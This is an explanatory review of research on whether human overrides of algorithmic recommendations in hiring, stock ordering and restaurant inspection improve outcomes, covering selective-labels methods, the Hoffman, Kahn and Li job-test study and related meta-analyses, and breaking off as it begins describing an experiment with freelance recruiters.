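# Human overrides of algorithmic recommendations in hiring, inventory and inspection decisions

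## What is an override, and how can anyone tell whether it helped?

Many organisations use software to advise on decisions they make repeatedly, such as which applicant to hire, how many cartons of a product to order, or which restaurant to inspect. Often a manager, shop employee or inspector can override the advice by doing something else. Economists, computer scientists and operations management researchers have studied the results of these overrides. A recurring difficulty is that they can see what happened after an override, but to judge whether it helped, they need to know what would have happened if the person had followed the advice.

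### The terms

A recommendation is the software's output for one case, such as a score, a rank, an order quantity or a place to inspect. An override is a final human decision that differs from the recommendation. Discretion is the right to override, whether or not anyone uses it. Adherence is the share of recommendations that people carry out unchanged. The invented cases below show each term in three settings.

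| Term | Hiring | Stock ordering | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | A job test rates Applicant A above Applicant B | The system proposes 60 cartons of milk for Friday | A model puts a bakery at the top of the week's list |
| Override | The manager hires B | The store orders 80 | The inspector goes to a fish bar instead |
| Discretion | The manager may hire either | The store may change any quantity before the order goes out | The inspector may visit sites that are not on the list |
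| Adherence | The manager hires the top-rated applicant for 45 of 50 vacancies (90%) | The store leaves 700 of 1,000 proposed quantities alone (70%) | The inspector visits 12 of 20 recommended sites (60%) |

A manager with complete discretion to override recommendations may never do so. High adherence doesn't prove that people defer to the software, since they may have reached the same decisions on their own. Adherence also doesn't measure the size of an override. If the software recommends 60 cartons, a store that orders 61 lowers the figure as much as one that orders 120.

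Counting overrides requires a record of what was recommended, and researchers do not always have one. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied caseworkers in St. Louis who place homeless households in either emergency shelter or scarcer transitional housing. Before they could look for departures from the standing rule, the researchers had to reconstruct it from administrative data using decision trees (models that sort cases through a series of simple questions). Some apparent overrides may therefore be errors in the reconstruction.

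### Why organisations allow overrides

The usual case for discretion is that people have private information, meaning relevant facts that the software lacks. A hiring manager might learn in the interview that an applicant with a middling test score has done the same job for years. A store manager might know that a street festival will triple Saturday's sales. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from emergency medicine, where a standard score helps doctors decide whether to admit a patient with gastrointestinal bleeding. The score leaves out blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's electronic record may not mention them either, but a doctor can ask the patient.

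Most software is also designed for a single goal, while the organisation has several. A forecast of health violations leaves out travel time and how long overdue a visit is, two of the considerations examined in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a study of restaurant inspectors by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues. An inspector who skips the top-ranked site to visit three overdue ones on a single street may be serving the department well, even if she finds fewer violations that day. In other settings, the official goals conflict. Pokharel and colleagues describe frontline workers whose rules put the most vulnerable household first, but whose superiors judge them by results that favour whichever household would benefit most. Such a worker may override a recommendation because she disagrees with its goal, even though she accepts the facts behind it.

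Glaeser and colleagues add that organisations want somebody to catch the occasional bad recommendation. A human decision-maker also provides accountability, because a rejected applicant or the owner of a closed restaurant can ask a person for reasons, and the organisation can hold that person responsible for the answer. Alur and colleagues caution that there are often moral or institutional reasons like these to prefer a human decision-maker, and a comparison of accuracy does not account for them.

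The same freedom also allows bias and noise. Bias is systematic error, or a preference that departs from the organisation's goal in a consistent direction. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) cites a case study of elite professional-services firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important determinants of who got the job. A manager who likes fellow sailors, for example, will repeatedly override a test in their favour. Such a preference may or may not create a group disparity, a difference in outcomes between groups such as men and women.

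Noise is inconsistency between people, or within one person, on similar cases. Alur and colleagues cite a study by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by the Louisiana State University football team, although the losses had nothing to do with the defendants. Similarly, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges deciding on pretrial release seemed to respond to uninformative variation as if it were informative. Noise can do damage even without ill will or a fixed preference. Good software is right most of the time, so an override made for no good reason will usually reverse a correct recommendation.

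An observer who sees only the override cannot tell whether it reflects private information, bias or noise. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a firm faces this problem when a manager hires somebody with a poor test score, because the manager may have had evidence in the applicant's favour, been biased or simply been mistaken.

### The formula and the broken leg

Psychologists were arguing over whether experts or formulas make better judgments long before shops had ordering software. In 1954 Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' informal judgments with formulas built on past rates. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts the evidence. In the earliest study, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 21 facts about men who came before the Illinois parole board as 0 or 1 and added up the points. His tally was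 right about 86 percent of the men it marked as safe to release and 51 percent of those it marked as likely violators, compared with 85 and 30 percent for one prison psychiatrist and 80 and 51 percent for another. Later reviews found that formulas usually matched or beat experts in other fields too. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons in 2000 and found mechanical methods clearly better in 46 percent, roughly level with the expert in 48 percent, and clearly worse in fewer than 6 percent. A 2006 review of 48 comparisons by Ægisdóttir and colleagues had similar results, with statistics better in 52 percent and the expert better in 10 percent.

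Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a justified override. A table of past behaviour shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of his going near zero, and will be right to ignore the table. Meehl granted that people can spot such decisive facts, but he thought someone should still count how often experts are right when they insist that a case is different. If their record in those cases is worse than the table's, the organisation should follow the table.

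Recht argues that the formula wins this contest almost by definition. Cases with identical recorded data, *x*, form a group, and *q(x)* is the share of that group in which the outcome occurs. If the contest is judged by the average score over all cases, the best prediction for everyone in a group depends only on *q(x)* and the scoring rule. For a yes-or-no forecast scored by accuracy, the best answer is "yes" whenever *q(x)* exceeds one half. An expert who has only *x* to go on can at best match that rule.

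The proof covers only the information in *x*, which doesn't include a broken leg. Meehl framed his contest so that both sides had the same information, but in a workplace they usually don't. Recht's reasoning still gives a useful standard for the workplace. If only accuracy matters, an override makes sense when the person knows something that moves the probability to the other side of 50 percent. If the software estimates an applicant's chance of success at 80 percent and a manager thinks it is 60, the manager has no reason to override the software, because both estimates are above 50 percent.

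Recht notes that statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes, and that medical risk scores may go unrevised for decades. A rule that beat the experts when it was new may not beat them now, so the lopsided historical record of formulas against experts is weaker evidence about any particular piece of software than it seems.

### A hundred cases

Staff need some ability to spot the software's errors before their overrides improve the results. Suppose that software gives a yes-or-no answer in each of 100 cases and is right in 80, and that staff reverse 30 of its answers at random. About a fifth of those 30, or 6, will be errors, which the reversal corrects. The other 24 were right, and the reversal makes them wrong. The number of correct answers falls from 80 to 62 (80 + 6 − 24).

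Suppose the staff choose better than that, and 8 of the 30 answers they override are errors. In a single batch of 100, 8 could easily be luck. If the staff keep it up over many batches, they must know something that the software's answers do not reflect. The organisation still ends up with 80 + 8 − 22 = 66 right answers, which is 14 fewer than if the staff had overridden nothing.

If staff reverse *n* recommendations and *c* of those were wrong, the number of right answers changes by *c* − (*n* − *c*), or 2*c* − *n*. Staff therefore break even only if half of their reversals correct errors, which here means 15 of 30. That is two and a half times the rate at which errors occur. If they correct more than 6 errors but fewer than 15, they have private information, yet the organisation would do better without their overrides.

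More accurate software widens that gap. If it is right in 95 cases of 100, a random reversal corrects an error only one time in twenty, but reversals must still correct errors half the time to break even. This doesn't justify banning overrides. If the staff in the earlier example reversed only the 6 answers they doubted most, and 5 of those were errors, they would end up with 84 correct answers, compared with 80 for the software alone. Whether overrides help depends largely on how well people can tell their strong reasons from their weak ones.

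A count of right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose all 30 reversals change "leave alone" to "inspect", and a missed violation does the public three times as much harm as a wasted visit. Staff who correct 8 errors and spoil 22 right answers then prevent 24 units of harm and add 22, so their overrides help slightly, even though a simple count shows more answers spoiled than corrected. The result depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, which most organisations have never written down. This is partly why Kleinberg and colleagues ask researchers to specify what the decision-maker is trying to achieve before they compare people with machines.

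### Outcomes that nobody sees

The example assumes that somebody can later mark all 100 answers, which is impossible in hiring and inspection. A firm that hires Applicant B over the applicant the test recommended sees how B performs but never learns how the other applicant would have done. An inspector learns only about the kitchens he enters. Every override in these settings therefore leaves the counterfactual unknown, meaning what would have happened had the decision-maker followed the recommendation.

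Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known outcomes are chosen by judges rather than at random. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the more general point that decisions that screen people in or out hide the outcomes a risk score is supposed to predict. The literature survey in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in hiring pipelines, financial auditing, child welfare and medical testing.

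Using outcomes from similar cases to fill in missing ones can mislead, because someone chose which cases would have outcomes. Suppose we estimate how a rejected applicant with a high score would have done by taking the average for high scorers whom the firm hired. If managers turned some high scorers down for good reasons that came out in the interview, the ones they hired are better than the ones they rejected, and the average makes the software's advice look better than it was. If managers turned down strong applicants out of prejudice, the average can make the advice look worse than it was. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as *Y* = *Z* × *Y\**, where *Y\** is the true outcome, *Z* is 1 if the decision-maker selected the case and 0 if not, and *Y* is the recorded outcome. When the decision-maker has information that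 the data lack, the paper obtains only a range for the quantity of interest instead of a single number. This is usually the situation with overrides, since private information is the main reason for allowing them.

Stock ordering has less of this problem, especially when the store orders more than the system proposed. If the system proposes 40 cartons, the store orders 60, and customers buy 50, the store can calculate that ordering 40 would have lost ten sales. If the system proposes 60 and the store orders 40 and sells out, the record shows 40 sales but not how many more cartons customers would have bought.

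### How researchers recover the comparison

The most direct way to tell whether overrides help is to choose at random which ones take effect. People enter their overrides as usual, and the organisation honours some and follows the algorithm's recommendation in the other cases. Because chance alone decides which overrides are honoured, the difference in average results between the two groups measures what the overrides did. A field experiment with merchants at a seller of spare parts used this method. Few organisations would accept it for decisions about people, because a firm would have to hire applicants whom its own managers had turned down. People who learn that many of their overrides are ignored may also take less care over them, or ask for a bigger change than they want.

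Broader experiments can randomise which managers have discretion to override recommendations. This measures the effect of having discretion, including any effect on morale or effort. Others can randomise whether people see a recommendation at all. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) credit Imai and colleagues with the first randomised field experiment on how a risk-assessment aid affects pretrial decisions in American courts. Such an experiment can show whether the tool improves decisions but not, by itself, whether people were right when they rejected the tool's advice.

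Without an experiment, researchers can compare people who override often with people who seldom do. Hoffman and colleagues did this with managers who saw colour-coded results from a job test. They reasoned that if managers go against the test only when they know better, those who do so more often should end up with better hires. Worse hires among frequent overriders would therefore mean that at least some overrides come from bias or mistakes.

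That inference needs two assumptions. The first is that the count of overrides reflects what managers chose. Hoffman and colleagues could see applications and hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a lower scorer only after every top scorer had declined an offer would appear to have ignored the test. The second is that managers had applicants of similar quality in ways the test does not measure. A manager whose top scorers are unusually weak in those ways has good reason to consider lower scorers, and will probably get poor hires whatever she does. Her overrides would then count as evidence against overriding, even though they were sensible. Hoffman and colleagues ran further checks for both problems, but a comparison of this kind cannot rule them out as random assignment would.

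Lakkaraju and colleagues also use differences between people, in a method they call contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, so that nearly all outcomes are known, and a stricter judge releases 70. Researchers remove from the lenient judge's 90 the 20 whom the software rates as riskiest. They can then compare the failure rate of the remaining 70 with that of the strict judge's 70, without guessing what a jailed defendant would have done. Both judges must receive similar defendants, as they do when a court assigns cases more or less at random, and one judge must be lenient enough to provide the starting group. The software can only remove people from that group, not add anyone the lenient judge detained. A firm could use the method if one recruiter passes almost everybody, but not if all its recruiters are equally choosy.

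Inspection departments can also put human and algorithmic picks on the same list. In the restaurant pilot that Glaeser and colleagues studied, inspectors ranked restaurants by their own judgment, and two algorithms ranked them too. The department shuffled the top picks together and gave them to inspectors without saying that some came from an algorithm. With this design, the department learns the outcomes at restaurants that inspectors might never have chosen, and inspectors have less reason to treat those restaurants differently. The design is weaker if inspectors can skip restaurants on the list, as they could in this pilot. If they visit an algorithm's pick only when it also looks bad to them, the visited picks will be worse kitchens than the skipped ones, and the algorithm will seem more accurate than it is.

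A much easier approach is to run the software on old cases and work out what would have happened if everyone had followed it. This can work fairly well for stock, although sales records don't show how much more customers would have bought when shelves were empty. It is harder for inspections because of selective labels, meaning that results exist only for the sites inspectors chose to visit. Suppose that a model's top 100 sites for last year include 60 that inspectors visited, and that 30 of those had violations. Nobody visited the other 40. If inspectors had followed the model, they would have found violations at between 30 and 70 sites. If they found violations at 45 of the 100 sites they actually visited, it is impossible to tell from the records which list was better.

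To get a single number, the researcher must assume something about the 40 unvisited sites. The usual assumption is that they resemble visited sites with the same recorded features, which here gives 50 violations and puts the model narrowly ahead. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* derives exact answers from this assumption and a second one, that every kind of site had a real chance of being visited. Both can fail for ordinary reasons. Inspectors may have skipped the 40 because they knew that half of them had shut for refurbishment, which would break the first assumption. The second fails if a department never visits florists, because it then has no data on them.

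The last approach is to test whether people have information that the software lacks, rather than whether they outperform it. Alur and colleagues built a statistical test for this. If people add no information to the software's inputs, their decisions should be unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same inputs.

To check, the researchers pair cases whose inputs are identical or nearly identical. They toss a coin for each pair and swap the two human decisions in the data if it lands heads. Then they count the errors in the shuffled data and repeat the process many times. If people were choosing at random between the paired cases, their real decisions would contain about as many errors as the shuffled ones. If almost every shuffle produces more errors, people must have been telling apart cases that look the same, or nearly the same, in the software's inputs.

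They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, using the nine inputs to the standard risk score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, a swap would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed them in 2, and left the number unchanged in the rest. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand did as well as the doctors. The doctors plainly had information beyond those nine inputs, though some of it might be in hospital records that a richer model could use.

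But the doctors' decisions were less accurate than a simple cut-off. Doctors admitted 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return after being sent home. Measured against those outcomes, 55 percent of their decisions were right. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66 percent of the time. It would have admitted 97 percent of the patients who needed a bed, compared with the doctors' 99 percent. This is close to a real version of the staff who catch 8 errors in 30, and here too some mistakes are worse than others. A doctor has more to fear from sending a bleeding patient home than from admitting someone unnecessarily, and the extra two percentage points may justify many unnecessary admissions.

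A positive result therefore shows that human judgment has something worth keeping, but not whether the current way of using it helps. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) take up that second problem in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They look for groups of cases that algorithms cannot tell apart, check whether human judgment adds anything within each group, and use it only where it does. They find that algorithms often outperform people on average, but that human judgment improves predictions in particular cases that can be identified in advance.

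The pairing test also works poorly when the software uses hundreds of inputs, because hardly any two cases then match. The hospital was a favourable place to try it because most outcomes were visible whatever the first doctor did. Specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided on urgent treatment, and the records showed which discharged patients came back. An employer has no such record of the people it turned away.

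The test is harder to interpret when people act on a case as well as predict it. Schechtman and colleagues applied a version of it to student advisers at Georgia State University, who worked with an early-warning system and recorded what they did at 5,269 meetings, choosing from a list of 20 interventions. For five interventions, the advisers' choices were related to students' later grades or persistence in ways that the recorded data could not explain. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances, which may explain why. But an adviser who sent students to an excellent tutor at random would produce the same statistical pattern as one who picked exactly the students who needed tutoring, because the tutoring itself raises grades. Schechtman and colleagues conclude that passing the test is necessary for expert targeting but does not prove it, and that observational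 data alone cannot prove it. The same problem applies to a manager who gives extra coaching to the people she hired against a hiring test's recommendation, and to an inspector whose visit prompts the owner to clean the kitchen.

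## Do hiring managers who overrule a job test hire better workers?

Hoffman and colleagues compared the workers hired by different managers at 15 firms that gave applicants a job test and let managers overrule it. The people hired by the managers who overruled the test most often left their jobs sooner.

### A traffic-light test at 15 firms

The firms all hired for the same low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name it, but they compare it to data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised tests. Each worker did essentially one task, alone. An outside company supplied the test, an online questionnaire that took 30 to 60 minutes and covered computer skills, personality, reasoning and hypothetical situations at work. An algorithm built on the records of earlier workers converted the answers into a colour: green for high potential (48 percent of applicants), yellow for moderate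 (32 percent) and red for low (20 percent).

Recruiters ("HR managers" in the study) had the colour as well as the CV and the interview to judge by. Their firms encouraged them to consider the colour, and a few had policies against hiring low scorers, but recruiters were still largely free to overrule the test.

The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Retention mattered to these firms because workers spent their first weeks in paid training and half of those who left did so within 99 days. The data cover about 266,000 hires, of whom about 91,000 joined after their location adopted the test. For that later period, the data also include the test's colour ratings for about 400,000 applicants and show which of 445 managers handled each one.

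Hires stayed about 25 percent longer once a location had the test, and the share who lasted at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. The researchers estimated these effects by comparing changes in tenure at locations that had the test with changes at locations that had not yet adopted it. Managers could overrule the test throughout, so these figures measure its effect as managers used it. No firm in the study is known to have hired strictly by the test's colour ratings.

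### Two reasons for an exception

Hoffman and colleagues define an exception as a manager hiring a lower-scored applicant while a higher-scored one goes unhired. They built a model to predict how exceptions affect the quality of hires, depending on why managers make them. For simplicity, the model has only two test ratings, green and yellow.

Each applicant has a value to the firm, *a*. Green applicants are worth more on average than yellow ones, but the two groups overlap, and many yellow applicants are better than many green ones. The firm has a fixed number of jobs to fill and wants the highest average *a* among its hires.

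The manager also cares about *b*, which is anything else that attracts her to an applicant, such as a shared hobby or a false impression from an interview she trusts too much. Her payoff from hiring the applicant is (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*, where *k*, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives *b*. The model assumes that *b* is unrelated to *a* or to the test colour.

She cannot observe *a* directly. The interview and CV give her a signal, *s* = *a* + *ε*, where *ε* is random error. She combines the signal with the colour to estimate *a*. If the signal is very noisy, she rates every green applicant close to the green average, and if it is precise, she relies on it and largely ignores the colour. She then hires everyone whose expected payoff to her is above a cut-off, which depends on how many places she has to fill.

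A yellow gets in ahead of a green more easily when the average difference between the colours is small compared with the spread of the manager's own ratings. The paper expresses this as a ratio:

(1 − *k*)(*μ*G − *μ*Y) ÷ √((1 − *k*)²*σ*² + *k*²*σ*b²)

Here *μ*G − *μ*Y is the average difference in value between greens and yellows, *σ*² is the variance of the manager's estimates of *a* among applicants of one colour, and *σ*b² is the variance of *b*. A manager with a better signal can tell applicants of the same colour apart, which raises *σ*² and lowers the ratio. A manager with a larger *k* cares less about the difference between the colours, which also lowers the ratio, so both kinds of manager make more exceptions.

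For a given signal, a larger *k* always lowers the average value of a manager's hires, but if *k* is zero, a better signal always raises it. Suppose one manager makes more exceptions than another and gets worse hires. If her *k* were zero, her extra exceptions could only come from a better signal, and her hires would be better. So her *k* must be above zero.

Some invented numbers show how far this reasoning goes. Suppose that half the applicants are green, the firm hires one applicant in five, the average green is worth one point more than the average yellow, and values within each colour have a standard deviation of 2. The paper's formulas then give these results:

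| Who chooses | Yellows among the hires | Average value of a hire (average yellow = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The test alone, picking greens at random | 0% | 1.00 |
| Manager with a weak signal and no bias | 18% | 2.07 |
| Manager with a perfect signal and no bias | 33% | 3.39 |
| Manager with a weak signal and strong bias | 33% | 1.35 |

(The weak signal has an error variance of 12. The biased manager has *k* = ½, and her *b* has a variance of 3.)

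The last two managers hire the same share of yellows, so a firm that only counted exceptions could not tell its best recruiter from its worst. The biased manager makes more exceptions and gets worse hires than the unbiased manager with the same weak signal. Hoffman and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data. But even the biased manager does better than the test alone, because her weak signal still carries some information. The pattern would therefore prove that some exceptions have a cause other than knowledge, but not that the firm should stop its managers from making them, which depends on the strength of the bias and the quality of the signal. Hoffman and colleagues prove that, for any given signal, the firm does better to hire by the test once the bias exceeds a certain level.

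The model's *b* covers both bias and noise. A manager's lasting preference for fellow sailors and a mood that changes between interviews would enter the formula in the same way. If the pattern appears, it could therefore come from either or both.

### Counting exceptions

A raw count of exceptions would be unfair to managers who had few greens to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues therefore grouped applicants into pools, each made up of the people one manager was considering for one location in one month. They counted every pair in which a hired applicant had a worse colour than an unhired one, then divided by the largest number of such pairs that the pool allowed:

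Exception rate = [hired yellows × unhired greens + hired reds × (unhired greens + unhired yellows)] ÷ maximum possible exceptions

Suppose that 10 greens, 5 yellows and 5 reds apply for four jobs, and the manager hires 3 greens and 1 yellow. She hired the yellow ahead of 7 greens, which counts as 7 exceptions. The most exceptions she could have made is 60, by hiring four reds, each ahead of 10 greens and 5 yellows. Her exception rate is 7 ÷ 60, or about 12 percent. If she had hired a red instead of the yellow, she would have made 12 exceptions, a rate of 20 percent. A manager who chose four applicants at random would average about 21 exceptions, or 35 percent.

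The exception rate averaged 22 percent across the real pools. Some managers consistently made more exceptions than others, and the standard deviation across managers was 10 percentage points. Few managers ignored the colours altogether, since 86 percent of hires came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced.

### What happened to the hires

The researchers compared managers at the same location, and the average worker was hired at a location with 11 managers. They also adjusted for the job, the month, local unemployment, the number of applicants and the applicants' colour ratings on the test. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time. That is about a week, since completed stays averaged 116 days after testing began. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost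 zero to about 11 percent. The estimated difference in tenure between a manager near the top of the range for exceptions and one near the bottom is about 15 percent.

The same pattern appeared across locations. The test lengthened tenure by about 25 percent at a location with an average exception rate, but the estimates imply a gain of only about 10 percent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

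The strength of the result depends partly on how the researchers count exceptions. Under the main measure, hiring a yellow applicant ahead of 20 greens counts as 20 exceptions. The researchers also tried a points system in which each hire earns points for their colour and the number of people passed over matters much less. With all the adjustments included, the estimated loss of tenure was 7 percent under one version of that system and about 1.5 percent under another, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

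A second test checked more directly whether individual exceptions were right. Sometimes a manager passed over a green applicant for a yellow one from the same pool, and the firm hired the green in a later month. If the manager had seen something special in the yellow, the yellow should have stayed longer. The passed-over greens instead stayed about 4 percent longer, although that difference could easily be chance. The evidence against hiring reds was stronger. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 percent longer than the red, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12 percent longer.

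This comparison includes only passed-over applicants who were still available later and whom the firm then wanted. Those it never hired may have been worse. Still, the results suggest that overruling the test did harm mainly when managers hired reds. Greens and yellows lasted about as long under managers who made many exceptions as under those who made few, but reds hired by managers who made many exceptions appeared to do worse than other reds.

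Managers with higher exception rates did not hire more productive people, so faster work did not make up for their hires' shorter stays. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, such as calls handled or items entered, for about a quarter of all hires. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with an estimated fall of 0.11 units an hour, against an average of 8.4, and the data rule out all but a trivial gain.

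Workers rated green, yellow and red produced similar amounts per hour, and adopting the test did not measurably raise output. The test was better at predicting who would stay, which the testing company advertised as a main purpose. Judging managers by how long their hires stay therefore compares them with the test on what it does best. Hoffman and colleagues also checked speed, but had no usable measure of work quality or of how pleasant somebody was to work with.

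### Could the managers have been right?

The largest gap in the data is still that it lacks records of job offers. A yellow hired only after the greens declined counts as an exception, and might also leave early for the same reason the greens declined, such as better jobs nearby. The researchers repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as hires, which covered 84 percent of hires, and found similar results. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a manager with ten places and twelve greens will still need yellows if five greens decline.

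The firms also did not assign exception rates at random. Comparing managers at the same site removes differences between sites, and averaging each manager's record over about 18 pools reduces the effect of an occasional month with weak greens. But a manager could face worse conditions than her colleagues all year. If one recruiter always hires for the night shift, more greens may decline her offers and more of her hires may leave, even if her judgment is excellent. The adjustments for job type would account for this only if the firm's records listed night work as a separate position.

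Some managers may have had no strong opinion about the people they hired. A manager at the testing company told the researchers that recruiters always had hiring targets, such as 20 new starters by the first of March, and often had targets for short-term tenure too. A recruiter who is three people short at the end of February may take whoever can start on Monday. The model treats this as bias because she is pursuing something other than the applicant's long-run value. The firm might get better results by changing the deadline than by restricting her choices.

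Finally, the study compared managers with one another, not with a firm that hired by the test alone. In the April 2016 draft, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that firms could improve the quality of their workers by limiting managers' discretion. In the abstract of the 2018 journal version, they no longer advise firms what to do and make a narrower claim, that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken and not only because they know more.

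News coverage was based mostly on the early drafts and made stronger claims than either the early or later versions. Carrier Management (2015) reported that managers cannot beat a computer at hiring, which the study did not test. Some older figures are also still cited. An early draft by Hoffman and colleagues estimated that testing increased tenure by about 15 percent, while the later version estimates 25 percent. Human Resources Online reported that passed-over green applicants stayed 8 percent longer than the yellow applicants hired before them, which is twice the later estimate.

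### A shop chain that nearly ruled out reds

Autor and Scarborough (2004), in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a national retail chain that gave its managers less freedom to hire the lowest scorers. The chain's 1,363 stores replaced paper application forms with a computerised test between June 1999 and June 2000. Before the change, a manager with a vacancy would usually phone an applicant, hold an interview and decide soon afterwards. Under the new system, applicants also answered 100 personality questions, and managers received a score and a colour. The bottom quarter of scores were red, the next quarter yellow and the top half green.

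Managers still interviewed applicants and made the final choice, but the company strongly discouraged them from hiring reds, who made up fewer than 1 percent of hires. Typical tenure rose by 10 to 12 percent, compared with 25 percent at the 15 firms. Much of that gap comes from how the studies treated workers who had not yet left when the data ended. Hoffman and colleagues' main figure adjusts for these workers. When they counted only completed stays, as the retail study did, their estimate fell to about 14 percent. The two results are then close, with no sign that either policy on reds made the test more or less valuable. Autor and Scarborough did not measure what happened when managers went against a score.

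Autor and Scarborough mainly studied group disparity. Testing had no measurable effect on the racial mix of hires, even though minority applicants scored significantly lower than white applicants, and tenure rose by similar amounts for minority and white workers. They explain that if managers' informal judgments from interviews already implied the same average difference between the groups as the test did, the test gave managers no new reason to prefer one group and only helped them choose better within each. On this account, the effect on minority applicants depends on whether the test rates them lower, relative to white applicants, than managers already did. Hoffman and colleagues had no data on race, sex or age, so they could not check whether exceptions helped or hurt any group.

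### Formulas and experts with the same files

Neither field study separates what managers knew from how they used it. Studies like Meehl's, in which an expert and a formula judge the same files, come closer. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 such studies of workers and students. In what the paper calls the holistic method, experts combined test scores, interview ratings and other evidence in their heads, while the mechanical method applied one formula to every candidate. The experts had all the information the formula used, and sometimes more.

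The formula's predictions of job performance had an average correlation of 0.44 with later results, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions. If a firm hired the best-rated three of every ten applicants and performance followed a bell curve, the formula would give it workers about half a standard deviation better than the average applicant, and the experts about a third. A formula usually predicts a little less well for new people than for those used to build it. The strictest correction for this lowers the formula's correlation to 0.40, still well above the experts'.

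The formula's lead over the experts varied. For promotion, the formula had a correlation of 0.42 and the experts 0.36, but the strictest correction removed the difference. In one sample of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings predicted better than the formula, 0.74 to 0.54. The job-performance result is based on nine samples and fewer than 1,400 people.

Kuncel and colleagues think inconsistency is the most likely reason for the experts' poorer record. An assessor may give great weight to work history for one candidate and hardly any for the next. Earlier research suggests that this is usually unwise. Researchers worked out the average weight an expert gave each piece of evidence, then applied those weights to every case. The resulting formula predicted better than the expert it was based on. It kept all the expert's systematic errors and removed only the variation from case to case, so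 that variation must have done more harm than good. Other research found that experts' departures from a simple formula contained almost no useful information.

This gives a reason to suspect noise as well as bias in the exceptions that Hoffman and colleagues recorded. But the experts in the meta-analysis had to weigh a whole file themselves, while a manager who sees a green or red score has most of that weighing done for her and only has to decide whether she knows something that should change the answer.

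The same research found that people are good at gathering information but poor at combining it. An interviewer may be the only person who notices that an applicant understands the job unusually well. She can record that as a rating, and a formula can give it the same weight for every applicant, so she doesn't have to decide case by case how much it should count. Kuncel and colleagues doubt that many employers would give up expert judgment altogether, and also suggest that assessors could start from the formula's score, make only limited changes and write down their reasons. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic and mechanical combination in psychological assessment*, agree that combining information with a formula predicts better, and note that the evidence that employers rarely do this is mostly anecdotes or old surveys.

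### Skilled jobs and skilled managers

Hoffman and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to more complex work. The workers they studied worked alone on one simple task, and the recruiters did not supervise the people they hired, so the recruiters had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A head of engineering who will work with a new hire every day has more to learn from an interview and will soon find out if the hire was a mistake.

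They point to three studies of more skilled work in which human judgment was useful. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange found that managers' discretion over performance management could be valuable in a high-skilled service profession. Li and Agha found that reviewers of scientific proposals added information about quality that was missing from CVs and other numerical measures. Hoffman and Tadelis found that employees' opinions of their managers matched objective outcomes. None of these studies involved a manager overruling a hiring test. They show that people can know useful things about skilled work, but a good override requires more than that knowledge.

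Complex work probably gives managers more private information to use, but there is much less evidence that it makes them better at deciding when to act on it. The meta-analysis is a reason not to assume that it does. Several of its samples came from assessment centres, where trained staff watch candidates for management or officer posts perform exercises over hours or days. These experts knew the jobs and had rich evidence, but a formula using the same evidence still usually predicted better.

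Hoffman discussed the study again in 2026 in *The Hiring Revolution*, an Analysis Group interview about algorithmic hiring tools. He said that managers who often went against the test hired workers who stayed for less time on average, but that this pattern did not hold equally for every manager. He took this variation as a sign that some managers have better judgment than others, and argued that firms should guide their managers' judgment rather than remove people from hiring altogether.

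A firm's own records may not be enough to identify which managers, if any, overrule well. The 445 managers made about 205 hires each after testing began. Individual stays had a standard deviation of 138 days, so a manager's average over 205 hires would have a standard error of about 10 days. A higher exception rate typically shortened stays by only about 7 days. A firm would need more than 1,500 hires by a single manager to reduce the standard error to half that difference.

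## Do recruiters correct a screening tool's errors and group disparities, or add their own?

A manager's exception rate can reflect mistaken overrides of a hiring test, but it misses the times she accepts a recommendation she should have rejected, such as hiring a green applicant whose interview showed that he was unsuited to the job. Employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so the clearest evidence on both kinds of mistake comes from experiments on applicants whose ability had already been measured.

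### Better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 freelance recruiters to screen applicants for a software engineering job. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications and chose whom to call for an interview. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adults who had taken a maths test and told the recruiters to judge maths ability alone, so he could mark every decision right or wrong. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

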